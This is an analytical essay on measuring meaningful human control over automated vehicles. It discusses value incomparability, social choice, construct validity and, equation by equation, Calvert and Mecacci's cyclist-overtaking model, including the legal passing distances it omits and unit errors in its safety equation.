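The same argument applies to traffic. Suppose a city planner compares two overtaking policies. Under the cautious one, cars wait forty seconds longer on average and frighten fewer cyclists. She judges that neither policy is better. A colleague then shortens the wait under the cautious policy by one second. If the two policies had been exactly equal, this change would make the cautious one better, so if the planner still cannot say that it is better, they were not equal.

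A planner may judge that neither of two driving policies is better, and that a one-second improvement to the cautious policy wouldn't make it better than the other. No score can represent both judgements. If an engineer gives the original policies the same score, the improvement puts the cautious policy ahead. If the engineer gives them different scores, one of them was already better. Either way, the engineer has to overrule one of the planner's judgements.

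Philosophers disagree about what such a judgement means. The planner may just be ignorant, in which case better accident data would settle the matter. John Broome and others explain these cases by vagueness. "Better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and when a man is a borderline case, counting his hairs does not settle whether he is bald. Chang argues instead for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and their fields were too different for them to be exactly equal, but she thinks we can still compare their creativity.

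To show this, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, beginning with Michelangelo and ending with one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that one small difference in a single respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. *Parity and Comparability* (2016) objects that this premise about small differences may assume what she is trying to prove.

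The dispute affects what an engineer should do. If the planner only lacks knowledge, a correct score exists and more research should bring the model closer to it. If "better" is vague, several sets of scores are acceptable, and the engineer can run the model with each to see whether the vehicle's choice changes. If the two policies are on a par, exact scores will misrepresent them even after more research.

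One reply is that people trade these values off every day. A driver who passes a row of parked cars at 30 mph instead of 20 mph accepts more risk to other people to save a few seconds. A council that pays for a pedestrian crossing could have spent the money on a library. Some comparisons are also unavoidable. A vehicle behind a cyclist must either overtake or stay behind, and both options involve a trade-off between safety and time.

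The reply shows that people can choose, but they may not be applying a stable rate of exchange. Under what Amartya Sen calls maximization, a choice is justified if no other option is better. A person can make such a choice without knowing how much time a given amount of safety is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a series of career changes to explain the danger of choosing this way, and software updates could go wrong similarly. Suppose a manufacturer replaces overtaking policy A with policy B, which is not worse. A year later, it replaces B with a slightly poorer version of A, which is not worse than B. Each update was defensible, yet everyone is now worse off than they were under A. A fixed score would have prevented this, because if every update raises the score, the last policy must score higher than the first. That is a good reason to adopt a score, but somebody still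 has to decide the rate of exchange between time and safety.

Trade-offs can reveal a rate of exchange if they are consistent enough. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey proved that a ranking of combinations, such as "one metre of room and no wait" against "two metres and a minute's wait", can be enough to build interval scales for both components with a common unit. Among other conditions, the ranking must be complete, meaning that people judge one combination in each pair better or both equal. Raz's example suggests they cannot always do this. The components must also be independent. If a shorter wait is better when the cyclist has two metres of room, it must also be better when she has one. Holists about reasons, such as Dancy, would expect independence to fail in some cases.

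Some people also refuse certain trades. James Griffin used the term "trumping" for cases where any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another. A commuter might think that no saving of time could justify killing a cyclist. She can compare the two, but a weighted total misrepresents her view, because enough saved minutes will outweigh the death as long as saved time has some weight and its score has no ceiling.

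### Several people, several rankings

The planner could consult her own preferences, but on a real street several people's rankings matter, and they may not combine into one. Suppose the vehicle can pass a cyclist at once, wait for a gap, or follow the cyclist to the junction. The passenger is in a hurry, while the cyclist most fears a close pass. A resident would prefer no overtaking on her street, but if the car must pass, she wants it to do so before it reaches the school entrance.

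| Person | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Pass at once | Wait for a gap | Follow |
| Cyclist | Wait for a gap | Follow | Pass at once |
| Resident | Follow | Pass at once | Wait for a gap |

If they vote on each pair, two of the three prefer passing at once to waiting, two prefer waiting to following, and two prefer following to passing at once. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so there is no best option. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

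Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could reliably turn individual rankings into a collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states his conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure can handle any rankings that people might have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
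- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the collective ranking must always follow.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when a finite group of two or more people ranks at least three options. A designer who wants to combine separate rankings of the options by safety, time and legality has the same problem, with values in place of voters.

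The political scientist William Riker concluded that government by the will of the people was an incoherent idea. Others think it unreasonable to insist on all five conditions, and there are good reasons to relax some of them in traffic. Suppose the only question is how much room to leave, and each person has a favourite distance and likes other distances less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority voting among an odd number of voters then always produces a ranking, with the median favourite at the top. This is no longer guaranteed when the options also differ in waiting time.

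Arrow's procedures also use only each person's ranking, so they ignore that a close pass terrifies the cyclist while a short wait only bores the passenger. Arrow left out such information deliberately, writing that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. Suppose the passenger gives ten points to passing at once and four to waiting, and the cyclist gives two and seven. Passing at once wins by twelve to eleven. But the cyclist could equally have expressed the same feelings on a scale with twice as many points, giving four and fourteen, and waiting would then have won by eighteen to fourteen.

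Sen extended Arrow's framework to find out what richer information would allow. The main results are as follows.

| What is known about people's welfare | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Each person's ranking | No procedure that meets Arrow's conditions |
| The size of each person's gains and losses, on that person's own scale | Still none |
| Who is better or worse off than whom | Choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best |
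| How one person's gains and losses compare with another's | Adding up gains and losses |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports Sen's view that a planner may be justified in using such comparisons between people. This seems right in the overtaking example. Most people would say that a terrified cyclist is worse off than a passenger who is half a minute late. If the rule is to protect whoever is worst off, that judgement is enough to choose waiting over passing at once, with no need to add up scores. But an engineer cannot get the judgement from the two people's separate scores.

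### Whether the number measures the right thing

Even if the engineers overcame all these difficulties and agreed on a number that they called "cyclist safety", it could still measure something else. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity. A construct is something that researchers cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or a teacher's effectiveness. They infer it from things they can observe, using assumptions about how the two are related. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the intended construct.

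Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this idea to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). One of their cases concerns software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest need, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software underestimated Black patients' needs. The mistake was to treat cost as need, and it would not have been caught by checking the type of scale, since dollars form a valid ratio scale.

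Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. An engineer who used passing distance to measure a cyclist's safety could check it against each of them:

| Aspect | What to check | Passing distance as a measure of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, since very close passes are dangerous |
| Content validity | Does it cover the whole concept, and do people agree what the concept is? | It omits the car's speed and the cyclist's fear |
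| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Compare it with cyclists' reports of near misses |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else by accident? | A wide road produces large distances even if the car ignores cyclists |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes? | See whether cars that leave more room injure fewer cyclists |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it behave as theory leads one to expect? | See whether a wobbling child gets more room |
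| Consequential validity | What happens when people start to use it? | Manufacturers may send cars too far into the oncoming lane |

"Quantifying Meaningful Human Control" treats reliability separately, as whether repeated measurements give similar results. A laser sensor could measure passing distance very reliably even if that distance indicates little about safety.

An MHC score is harder to validate than passing distance. Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as an essentially contested construct, meaning that people disagree about what it is as well as how to measure it. The same is true of MHC. If Veluwenkamp is right about normative reasons, a score based on what people happen to want measures the wrong thing. Convergent validity is also hard to test without a second measure. Calvert and Mecacci did not compare their approach with any benchmark because they thought the comparison would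 not be valid. They cited a review by Batya Friedman and colleagues, which warned that some ethical risks may be impossible to quantify or observe.

### More control, but never full control

Calvert and Mecacci made modest claims for their numbers. They described normative notions as "intersubjective at best", meaning that people can at most agree on them. To quantify such notions, they wrote, researchers might have to make arbitrary choices or use psychometric methods, which psychologists use to measure attitudes and abilities. They doubted that values have stable, absolute numbers. They also argued that MHC has no theoretical maximum, even if everyone agreed on what its components mean and how much each matters, because different agents' reasons nearly always conflict somewhere and no vehicle can satisfy them all perfectly. They thought some comparisons were realistic, such as whether an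 element of control has increased or decreased over time.

Comparisons of more and less support an ordinal scale at most. "The vehicle is under more MHC after the update than before" passes the test that Suppes and Zinnes proposed, because any recoding that keeps the order leaves it true. Several other things that an engineer might want to say do not pass:

- "MHC improved more this year than last year" compares differences, which requires an interval scale.
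- "This car is under twice as much MHC as that one" requires a ratio scale.
- "This car is under 80% MHC" requires a maximum as well.

The lack of a maximum rules out only the last of these. Length has no maximum either, yet it is a standard example of a ratio scale. The other two statements fail because nobody has a procedure for showing that two increases in control are equal, or that one system has twice as much control as another.

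When Calvert and Mecacci wrote that MHC is "determined as a ratio rather than in binary terms", they probably meant only that it comes in degrees, since they went on to discuss the extent to which a system meets the two conditions. A ratio scale in the technical sense would need more than the comparisons they considered realistic, and a fraction of full control would need a maximum, which they denied exists.

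The score in their model adds tracking to tracing, so, like the totals for X and Y, it depends on how the modellers coded each of them. An engineer who tests two versions of the software on many streets has the same problem if she averages their scores. If version A does badly on one street and very well on another, while version B is middling on both, the version with the higher average could depend on the numbers assigned to those ratings. She could compare medians, which Stevens allows for ordinal data, but only if she can rank an encounter with a child on a narrow street against one with a racing cyclist on a wide road. If she can only compare the two versions on the same street with the same cyclist, she can call B better overall only when it does at least as well as A on every street and better on at least one.

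## How restricting the case makes a model possible

An engineer who cannot quantify every traffic situation can still try to quantify one. Calvert and Mecacci distinguished meaningful human control (MHC) over the whole traffic system, including its laws, driver training and roads, from MHC over a single vehicle. They focused on the single vehicle, then narrowed the case to one car, one cyclist and one manoeuvre.

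### From every situation to a few variables

Imagine a function F that gives the MHC score for any traffic situation, with inputs x and z. The modeller wants to study x, which contains a few features such as the gap between the car and the cyclist. Everything else about the situation goes into z, including the weather, the cyclist's age, the layout of the next junction and an unknown number of other things. Nobody can write out F(x, z), because nobody can list z. But a modeller who keeps z at a single value, z₀, needs only a much simpler function:

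g(x) = F(x, z₀)

In the 2020 case, x consists of the gap between the car and the cyclist, the gap between the car and the centre line, the car's speed, and the time it takes to get past. If each of these four quantities could take ten values, there would be at most 10,000 combinations, which a computer can evaluate almost instantly. The car chooses only its speed and how much room to leave. The score also depends on how the car's earlier encounters went.

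Restricting the case also gives a partial answer to holists such as Dancy. If a cyclist's comfort is a reason to stay behind on one road and a reason to pass on another, no single weight for comfort will be right on both, but one weight may be good enough for a single road with the other facts fixed. The features that still vary can affect each other. For example, a small gap is more dangerous at high speed. A formula can handle interactions between two or three known quantities, though.

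In a simulation, this works even for features that nobody has thought of, because a simulated street contains only what the programmer put there, while a real street may have a pothole or a barking dog that nobody listed.

### What each restriction buys

Each restriction removed something that Calvert and Mecacci would otherwise have had to model:

| Restriction | What the model can do without |
|---|---|
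| Regular, unchanging weather | Wet roads and gusts of wind |
| One stretch of two-way urban road | Junctions and traffic lights |
| One cyclist with a constant forward speed | A theory of how cyclists react to a car behind them |
| Car and cyclist treated as points | Their shapes and widths |
| A car at SAE level 4 | The driver's attention, and handovers between driver and car |
| Two reasons only, safety and a short trip | Everybody else's reasons |
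| Operational reasons presumed met | The details of steering and braking |
| Awareness of responsibility presumed | A measure of moral awareness |
| No change of mind once the car starts to pass | Decisions during the manoeuvre |

The cyclist rides at 4 metres per second, about 14 km/h, and sways from side to side in a wave with some randomness added. She never brakes, turns or looks round, so a formula can give her position at every moment, and the time needed to pass her is easy to calculate. Calvert and Mecacci allow 12 metres for the manoeuvre, covering the following distance, the length of the car and a buffer. At its preferred speed of 12 metres per second, the car gains 8 metres on her every second, so it needs about a second and a half to pass.

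During that second and a half, Calvert and Mecacci wrote, the car carries out the manoeuvre "blindly", even if the cyclist sways into its path. They therefore have to model only one decision per encounter, which is much easier than modelling a continuous series of decisions. But tracking requires behaviour that responds to reasons, and a driver who saw the cyclist swerve would brake or steer away. The model leaves out the response to reasons at the moment when the cyclist is in most danger.

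Calvert and Mecacci assumed that the driver or the vehicle's designers are aware of their responsibility, which left knowledge and capacity as the only parts of tracing to calculate. This assumption would hide a failure like the one with the bicycle trailer, where the engineers did not see accidents as their responsibility.

### What the case leaves out

The 2020 case covers parts of safety and efficiency, two of the thirteen categories of reason that Suryana and colleagues later found. It treats safety as a general human intention and efficiency as the driver's wish for a short trip. The drivers queuing behind the car, the residents and the legislator have no reasons of their own in the model. Neither does the cyclist, except so far as the general concern for safety protects her. There are no oncoming vehicles, only a centre line that the car should keep away from. The case also leaves out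 stressed or distracted drivers and communication between cars and traffic lights, which Calvert and Mecacci list as parts of the traffic system.

The paper describes these omissions inconsistently. According to the abstract, the case study considers moral standards and societal values, but according to the discussion, it excludes norms, values, moral standards and legal aspects because of their "immense complexity". Both statements can be true if the abstract means safety, which the conclusion gives as an example of a societal value. In that case, safety is the only societal value left in the model.

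The model simplifies even safety. The safety reason is meant to include the feeling of being unsafe, but Calvert and Mecacci calculate it from two distances and a speed. A nervous beginner and a racing cyclist therefore get the same safety value at the same distances and speed. Calvert and Mecacci chose the settings themselves, without asking cyclists how safe they felt, and described them as arbitrary but logical.

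*Quantifying Meaningful Human Control* gives different criteria for what to keep when simplifying. Its general advice is to keep the areas that are "most influential, relevant and changeable", but in its own case it keeps the components that are explicit, internal to the case and possible to quantify. A cyclist's fear may be highly relevant but hard to quantify, so a modeller who follows the practice in the case could remove something that the general advice would keep.

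Fixing a condition also limits where a model applies, but dropping a reason can make the model wrong even there. Calvert and Mecacci left out rain by assuming a dry day. Their model therefore doesn't cover wet days, and wet brakes aren't a concern on dry ones. But the law on overtaking applies on dry days too. Leaving it out gives it a weight of zero in the situation the model describes, so g(x) no longer equals F(x, z₀).

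### The law on passing distance

Calvert and Mecacci set the lane width at 1.2 metres, the free space left in a regular lane after subtracting the widths of an average car and a cyclist. By default, the cyclist rides 0.5 metres from the kerb, so a car that keeps to its lane can leave her at most 0.7 metres, and only by driving right along the centre line. Even if she sways all the way to the kerb, the gap cannot exceed 1.2 metres.

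That pass would be illegal in Germany. Under the German road traffic regulations, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), motor vehicles must leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres in built-up areas and 2 metres elsewhere. Austria requires the same distances, according to the government website oesterreich.gv.at's *Safety distance*, but a vehicle travelling at no more than 30 km/h may leave less if that is safe. The car in the model prefers to travel at about 43 km/h, so it would have to slow down to use this exception. Luxembourg requires 1.5 metres both in and out of town. A driver who cannot leave that much room must abandon the manoeuvre, according to the Luxembourg Police's *1.5 meter distance when overtaking a cycle*.

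Other places have different rules or none. According to Dozza's *How do drivers pass cyclists on European roads?*, Europe has no common policy and each country regulates overtaking for itself. Many countries have no legal minimum distance, according to the European Cyclists' Federation's *Road safety*. Lithuania has introduced a minimum of 1.5 metres, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Improving the Safety of Cycling in Europe*. The Australian state of New South Wales requires only 1 metre where the speed limit is 60 km/h or less, according to Bicycle NSW. The car in the model could meet that requirement without leaving its lane, but only while the cyclist was within 0.2 metres of the kerb.

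To obey German law with the cyclist at her default position, the car would have to cross the centre line by at least 0.8 metres. The regulations published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz also allow overtaking only if the driver can see that it will not hinder oncoming traffic at any point. Adding the legal passing distance would therefore undo much of the simplification, because the modellers would have to include oncoming vehicles, with their positions and speeds, and the car would have to predict whether the other lane will stay clear for long enough.

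Calvert and Mecacci could fairly defend the number 1.2 by saying they never offered the case as a method for driving. They called it an arbitrary example and warned readers not to analyse its absolute values too closely. But changing the number would not supply the missing rule. With a free width of 2 metres or more, the car could pass the cyclist legally and stay in its lane. A gap of 1.4 metres would still score slightly worse than one of 1.5 metres at the same distance from the centre line, and nothing in the score would mark it as illegal.

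"Immense complexity" is a good reason to leave out some parts of the law. The German regulations begin with a duty not to hinder or inconvenience anyone more than is unavoidable in the circumstances, which would be very hard to turn into a formula. The minimum passing distance is much easier to include, since a single inequality expresses most of it. Calvert and Mecacci describe the street as having "limited, but sufficient" space to pass the cyclist. German law also requires a "sufficient" distance to the side, but specifies at least 1.5 metres for cyclists in town.

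### How engineers restrict real vehicles and tests

Manufacturers restrict real vehicles to the conditions they were designed for, called the operational design domain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain that it typically covers material elements, such as road structure, obstacles and weather, and relational ones, such as how the vehicle and pedestrians are expected to interact. One could describe the 2020 case the same way, as a two-way urban street in regular weather with a single cyclist.

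But the two kinds of boundary have different effects. If a vehicle's domain excludes rain and it starts to rain, the vehicle has to stop safely or a person has to take over. The boundary of the 2020 case limits only what Calvert and Mecacci calculated. If a manufacturer built their formula into a car and sold the car without further restrictions, the car would keep using the formula in the rain.

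For testing, engineers commonly describe scenarios at three levels of detail:

| Level | What it contains | Overtaking a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | A car comes up behind a cyclist on a city street and decides when to pass |
| Logical | Variables and their possible ranges | The cyclist sways around a line 0.5 m from the kerb; the car has 60 s to pass |
| Concrete | One value for each variable | The cyclist is 0.3 m from the kerb; the car passes after 8 s at 12 m/s, leaving 0.6 m |

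The numbers in the last row are only an illustration. Calvert and Mecacci simulated 200 encounters, each a concrete scenario from the same logical one. Most of what they left out is lost between the first row and the second. "A cyclist" could be a courier or a child on her first ride to school, but when the cyclist is described only by speed and position, a courier and a child riding at the same speed along the same line are identical.

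An engineer can add the difference back, for example with a variable for the rider's age. She then has to decide how much extra room a child should get, which depends on values as well as accident statistics. Adding variables one at a time is a sensible way to extend a model, but each one requires more decisions of this kind.

The operational design domain and the three levels of scenario describe conditions but don't settle what a vehicle ought to do in them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed the moral operational design domain to fill this gap. They suggest that, for an automated vehicle, it could contain reasons such as avoiding accidents, reducing travel time and making older people more independent. The 2020 case includes versions of the first two.

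Engineers already have some ways to keep a machine within limits. Geofencing keeps a vehicle inside an area marked on a map. Envelope protection, which was developed for aircraft, blocks pilot commands that would take the plane outside its operating limits. Similar protection could stop a car from coming within 1.5 metres of a cyclist. The legal distance would then be a fixed limit on the available manoeuvres, however much time a closer pass would save. On the narrow lane in the 2020 case, a car that also had to keep to its own side would not be allowed to pass and would have to follow the cyclist.

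Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider moral limits the hardest to enforce. They expect the boundaries of the moral domain to remain blurred, because people disagree about morality and some morally relevant things cannot be quantified. They therefore want people to decide when a system should depart from its limits. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind the car, and the car can let it through only by passing 1.2 metres from the cyclist. A driver could judge whether to do it. If the car has no driver, somebody must decide remotely or have decided months earlier when writing the software.

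### Who decides where the boundary lies

Two researchers decided what the 2020 case would include, which is normal for a computer demonstration. For a vehicle on public roads, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues assign the task of defining the moral domain to designers and developers. They recommend reviewing earlier cases and holding interviews and workshops with the people concerned. They also call for an "inclusive specification", since those people's reasons may conflict. This would give cyclists and residents a say, but somebody would still have to decide whom to invite and what to do when participants disagree.

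Every model leaves things out, and some omissions are harmless rather than value judgements. For example, the model ignores the colour of the car, but it is hard to think of a reason for overtaking that depends on colour. A modeller can test a more doubtful omission by adding the missing reason in a rough form and checking whether the car chooses a different manoeuvre. Adding Germany's law on passing distance does change the choice, because it makes every pass within the lane illegal. If a reason changes the car's choice, leaving it out favours some people over others, whatever the modeller intended. Here, leaving out the law favours the passenger, who gets past sooner, over the cyclist, who gets less room.

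Fixing the conditions can also be a value judgement when the limits apply to a real service. Assuming dry weather in a simulation harms nobody, but a company that withdraws its automated cars whenever it rains affects real people. It protects cyclists from a system that might not cope, and it strands older passengers who can no longer drive. Engineers can estimate how much more dangerous the cars are in the rain, but they can't determine from that estimate how much danger to cyclists is acceptable to keep those passengers independent.

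Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that people must be free to decide that a system is unacceptable in certain contexts. A city with many lanes as narrow as the modelled one could require automated cars to stay behind cyclists there, or ban them from those streets.

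## The cyclist-overtaking model, equation by equation

Calvert and Mecacci's model for the restricted case has twelve equations, which they programmed in MATLAB. The equations give an MHC score to a car that comes up behind a cyclist. The car uses parts of this score to choose when to pass, how much room to leave and how fast to go.

Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, quantified what automation requires of drivers, using European standards for driving skills and road rules. They found that as automation increases, drivers need less practised skill and more knowledge. The 2020 model is instead about the vehicle, and Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving*, describe it as a quantitative formulation for vehicle control. Suryana (2026), in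 *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a Delft dissertation that Calvert helped to supervise, counts it among the first attempts to express human reasons formally. The dissertation calls these attempts hypothetical and notes that the 2020 proposal is not part of the control systems that AV engineers normally use.

The program runs the 200 encounters in steps of 0.1 seconds, and each encounter lasts at most 600 steps, or 60 seconds. The cyclist rides at 4 metres per second, and the car's preferred speed is 12 metres per second. By default, the cyclist is 0.7 metres from the centre line. If she moves into the car's path during a pass, the program records a "bad experience".

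### The score and the two reasons

The first two equations add things up:

MHC = Tracking + Tracing  (1)

Tracking = Rsafe + Rdur  (2)

Rsafe measures how far the car's situation satisfies people's wish to avoid an accident or feeling unsafe. Rdur does the same for the driver's wish for a short trip. All these quantities are unitless.

Calvert and Mecacci call the safety reason tactical and the duration reason strategic, terms from John Michon's theory of the driving task. The labels don't affect the arithmetic, because both reasons enter the sum in the same way.

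### The safety reason

Two equations produce Rsafe:

safety = [log(a1 × wvc / v) + log(a2 × wCL / v)] / b  (3)

Rsafe = max(min(safety, 1), 0)  (4)

Here wvc is the sideways gap between the car and the cyclist, wCL is the gap between the car and the centre line, and v is the car's speed. The parameters a1 and a2, both set to 1, weight the two gaps, and b, set to 5, scales the total down. Equation 4 sets any result below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

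Calvert and Mecacci chose logarithms because driving very close to something is dangerous, and the danger falls quickly as the distance grows. With natural logarithms, doubling one gap always adds about 0.14 to safety, so going from 10 to 20 centimetres adds as much as going from 50 centimetres to a metre. Halving the speed adds about 0.28 because speed appears in both logarithms.

At a given speed, safety depends only on the product of the two gaps. If the car stays between the cyclist and the centre line, the gaps add up to a fixed width, and their product is largest when they are equal. The safest place in the model is therefore exactly halfway, which is 0.35 metres from both the cyclist and the line when she is at her default position.

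Calvert and Mecacci describe v as the current speed. But a car waiting behind the cyclist would have to travel at her speed of 4 metres per second, so v makes more sense as the speed at which the car would pass.

### The duration reason

The driver's wish for a short trip has its own equation:

Rdur = c1 × 1 / (c√Tcyc) + (1 − c1) × (v0 − |v − v0|) / v0  (5)

The first part shrinks as Tcyc grows, where Tcyc is the time needed to pass the cyclist. The second part is largest when the car travels at exactly the desired speed, v0, which is 12 metres per second. The parameter c1 sets the relative weight of the two parts, and its value of 0.8 puts most of the weight on time.

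The parameter c is 3, but the expression c√Tcyc can mean two things. It may be the cube root of the time, with c showing which root to take, or three times the square root. At the desired speed, the two readings give quite different values:

| Tcyc | Rdur with the cube root | Rdur with three times the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 5 s | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 10 s | 0.57 | 0.28 |
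| 30 s | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 60 s | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The table assumes that Tcyc is in seconds, but the description of the equation does not give a unit. Counting Tcyc in steps of 0.1 seconds instead would lower every value in the table.

The paper also leaves unclear when Tcyc starts. At 12 metres per second the manoeuvre always takes 1.5 seconds, so if Tcyc covered only the manoeuvre, Rdur would stay the same however long the car waited. But Calvert and Mecacci report that Rdur falls quickly while the car is waiting, so Tcyc must include the wait, at least when the car is choosing whether to pass.

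### Knowledge and capacity

Tracing is the product of two numbers:

Tracing = Kn × Cap  (6)

Kn is the knowledge of the car or driver, and Cap is their capacity to do the task. Calvert and Mecacci multiply the two because they think either is useless without the other. For example, someone who knows how to drive but can neither move nor give instructions cannot use that knowledge.

Knowledge grows with the number of encounters, k:

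Kn = d1 + (1 − 1/kʰ) × (1 − d1)  (7)

The parameter d1, set to 0.4, is the knowledge the car starts with. At the first encounter k is 1, so 1 − 1/kʰ is 0 and knowledge is 0.4 whatever the exponent h may be. After that it climbs towards 1 with every encounter, whether or not the pass went well. The exponent determines how fast, and Calvert and Mecacci do not give its value. Three possible values show how much this matters:

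| Encounter | Kn if h = 0.2 | Kn if h = 0.5 | Kn if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

With an exponent of 1, the car gains nearly all the knowledge it can get within ten encounters, but with an exponent of 0.2, it still lacks a fifth of that knowledge at the end of the experiment.

Capacity depends on how the earlier passes went:

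Cap = d2 + min(1 − q × B/k, 1) × (1 − d2)  (8)

B is the number of bad experiences so far, written in the original equation as a sum of penalties, pk, which are 1 for a bad pass and 0 for a good one. The parameter q, set to 2, makes each bad pass count double, and d2 is 0.5. If two of the first ten passes went badly, B/k is 0.2, the bracket is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and capacity is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8.

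Calvert and Mecacci call d2 the base level of capacity, which suggests a minimum, but the equation allows capacity to fall below d2. Capacity falls to 0.5 with five bad passes in ten, and to 0 with ten in ten. The "min" in the equation has no effect because the number of bad passes cannot be negative, so the bracket never exceeds 1.

### The decision to pass

At each step the program compares safety and tracing with the duration reason. Calvert and Mecacci write the comparison in two ways:

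D = Tracing × Rsafe > Rdur  (9)

D = 2 × Kn × Cap × Rsafe − Rdur > 0  (10)

D becomes 1, and the car passes, when the condition is true. A car with more knowledge and a better record can pass at a lower safety value. Rdur measures how well the wish for a short trip is being satisfied, so a high Rdur holds the car back. When the car has just arrived behind the cyclist, the driver has lost little time and Rdur is high. As the wait goes on, Rdur falls, and a smaller safety value is enough to trigger the pass.

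Equation 10 rearranges equation 9 and adds a factor of 2. Calvert and Mecacci say that the 2 balances the variables and has no physical meaning, but it has a large effect on the car's behaviour. At the first encounter tracing is at most 0.4, so under equation 9 the left side could not exceed 0.4 even if safety were perfect. With the cube root, Rdur is still just above 0.4 after a full minute, so the car would never pass the cyclist in its first encounter. Under equation 10 the left side can reach 0.8, which makes passing possible.

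The car never abandons a pass, so the program checks where the cyclist went only afterwards. It then records the experience as good or bad and updates knowledge and capacity for the next encounter.

### The choice of distance and speed

While it waits, the car also adjusts how much room it plans to leave and how fast it plans to go:

Tracking(wvc + cpk × B, v) → max  (11)

The arrow means that the program searches for the distance and speed that maximise tracking. It leaves out tracing because knowledge and capacity change only between encounters.

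The term cpk × B corrects for bad experiences. Since cpk is 0.01 metres, each bad pass is meant to add one centimetre to the distance the car keeps from the cyclist in future.

Taken literally, equation 11 does not produce this increase. Suppose that 0.35 metres gives the best tracking and that ten bad passes have produced a correction of 0.10 metres. The search then returns 0.25 metres, because adding the correction brings the total to 0.35. The car therefore keeps the same distance as it would without any correction. Calvert and Mecacci state that the distance does increase, so their program presumably finds the best distance first and adds the correction afterwards.

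### The cyclist's movement

The last equation moves the cyclist from side to side:

wcyc(t) = m1 × sin(t / −5) + m2 × M(t)  (12)

The sine makes the cyclist sway in a regular wave, and M(t), a random number between 0 and 1, makes her less predictable. Calvert and Mecacci give m1 twice, first as 0.6 and then as 0.2, so the second value is presumably m2.

With these numbers, she sways a great deal. If the wave is added to her default position, she moves between 0.1 metres beyond the kerb and 1.1 metres into a lane that is only 1.2 metres wide. The random part can push her another 0.2 metres towards the centre line but never towards the kerb, so on average she rides about 0.6 metres from the kerb, a little further out than the default.

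The unit of t matters even more. If t is in seconds, one full wave takes about 31 seconds, and the wave moves the cyclist at most 0.18 metres sideways during the 1.5 seconds of a pass. If t is in steps of 0.1 seconds, a wave takes about 3.1 seconds, and she can swing 1.2 metres during one pass, almost from one extreme to the other. The second reading makes her very erratic, but it also makes it easier to explain why she is so often in the car's path in the model.

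Calvert and Mecacci adjusted their arbitrary starting values until the model was stable, and did not fit them to observed traffic. *A comparison of computational driver models using naturalistic and test-track data* (Kovaceva, Bärgman and Dozza, 2020) compared models of driver behaviour using recordings of real drivers overtaking cyclists in everyday traffic and on a test track. A model of driver behaviour needs to match what drivers do, whereas the 2020 MHC model was meant to demonstrate a method.

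### Testing the safety equation

The safety equation fails a simple test. Put the car halfway between the cyclist and the centre line, with 0.35 metres on each side, at 12 metres per second. In metres, metres per second and natural logarithms, which MATLAB's log function computes, equation 3 gives:

safety = [log(0.35/12) + log(0.35/12)] / 5 = (−3.53 − 3.53) / 5 ≈ −1.41

Equation 4 turns this into 0, which makes the left side of the decision rule 0. Since Rdur is always positive at this speed, the car never passes.

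Waiting for the cyclist to move over does not make the safety value positive. At 12 metres per second, the value exceeds 0 only if the car has more than 12 metres on each side, and the modelled lane allows at most about 0.6 metres. With that much room, the value is positive only below 0.6 metres per second, which is too slow to overtake a cyclist riding at 4 metres per second. Using base-10 logarithms, or dividing only the second logarithm by 5, changes the size of the result but leaves it negative.

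Calvert and Mecacci report that their car did pass the cyclist, so their program must have differed in some way from the equation and values in the article. One possible explanation is that it measured the gaps in centimetres and the speed in metres per second:

safety = [log(35/12) + log(35/12)] / 5 = (1.07 + 1.07) / 5 ≈ 0.43

Measuring the gaps in centimetres would give a sensible safety value between 0 and 1. Setting a1 and a2 to 100 and keeping the gaps in metres would have the same effect. At 12 metres per second, safety would then rise above 0 when the gap on each side exceeds 12 centimetres, and reach 1 at about 1.46 metres. These thresholds are at least plausible for a car and a bicycle.

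The centimetre reading is still a supposition. The article doesn't mention centimetres in connection with equation 3, and some other difference between the article and the program could also have produced positive values.

### One encounter, from approach to pass

In Calvert and Mecacci's description of a single encounter, the desire to overtake is low when the car arrives behind the cyclist. The duration reason then falls quickly and the desire grows. Meanwhile, the cyclist moves across the lane, and at some point there is enough room to overtake safely and enough desire to do so. Knowledge and capacity stay the same throughout.

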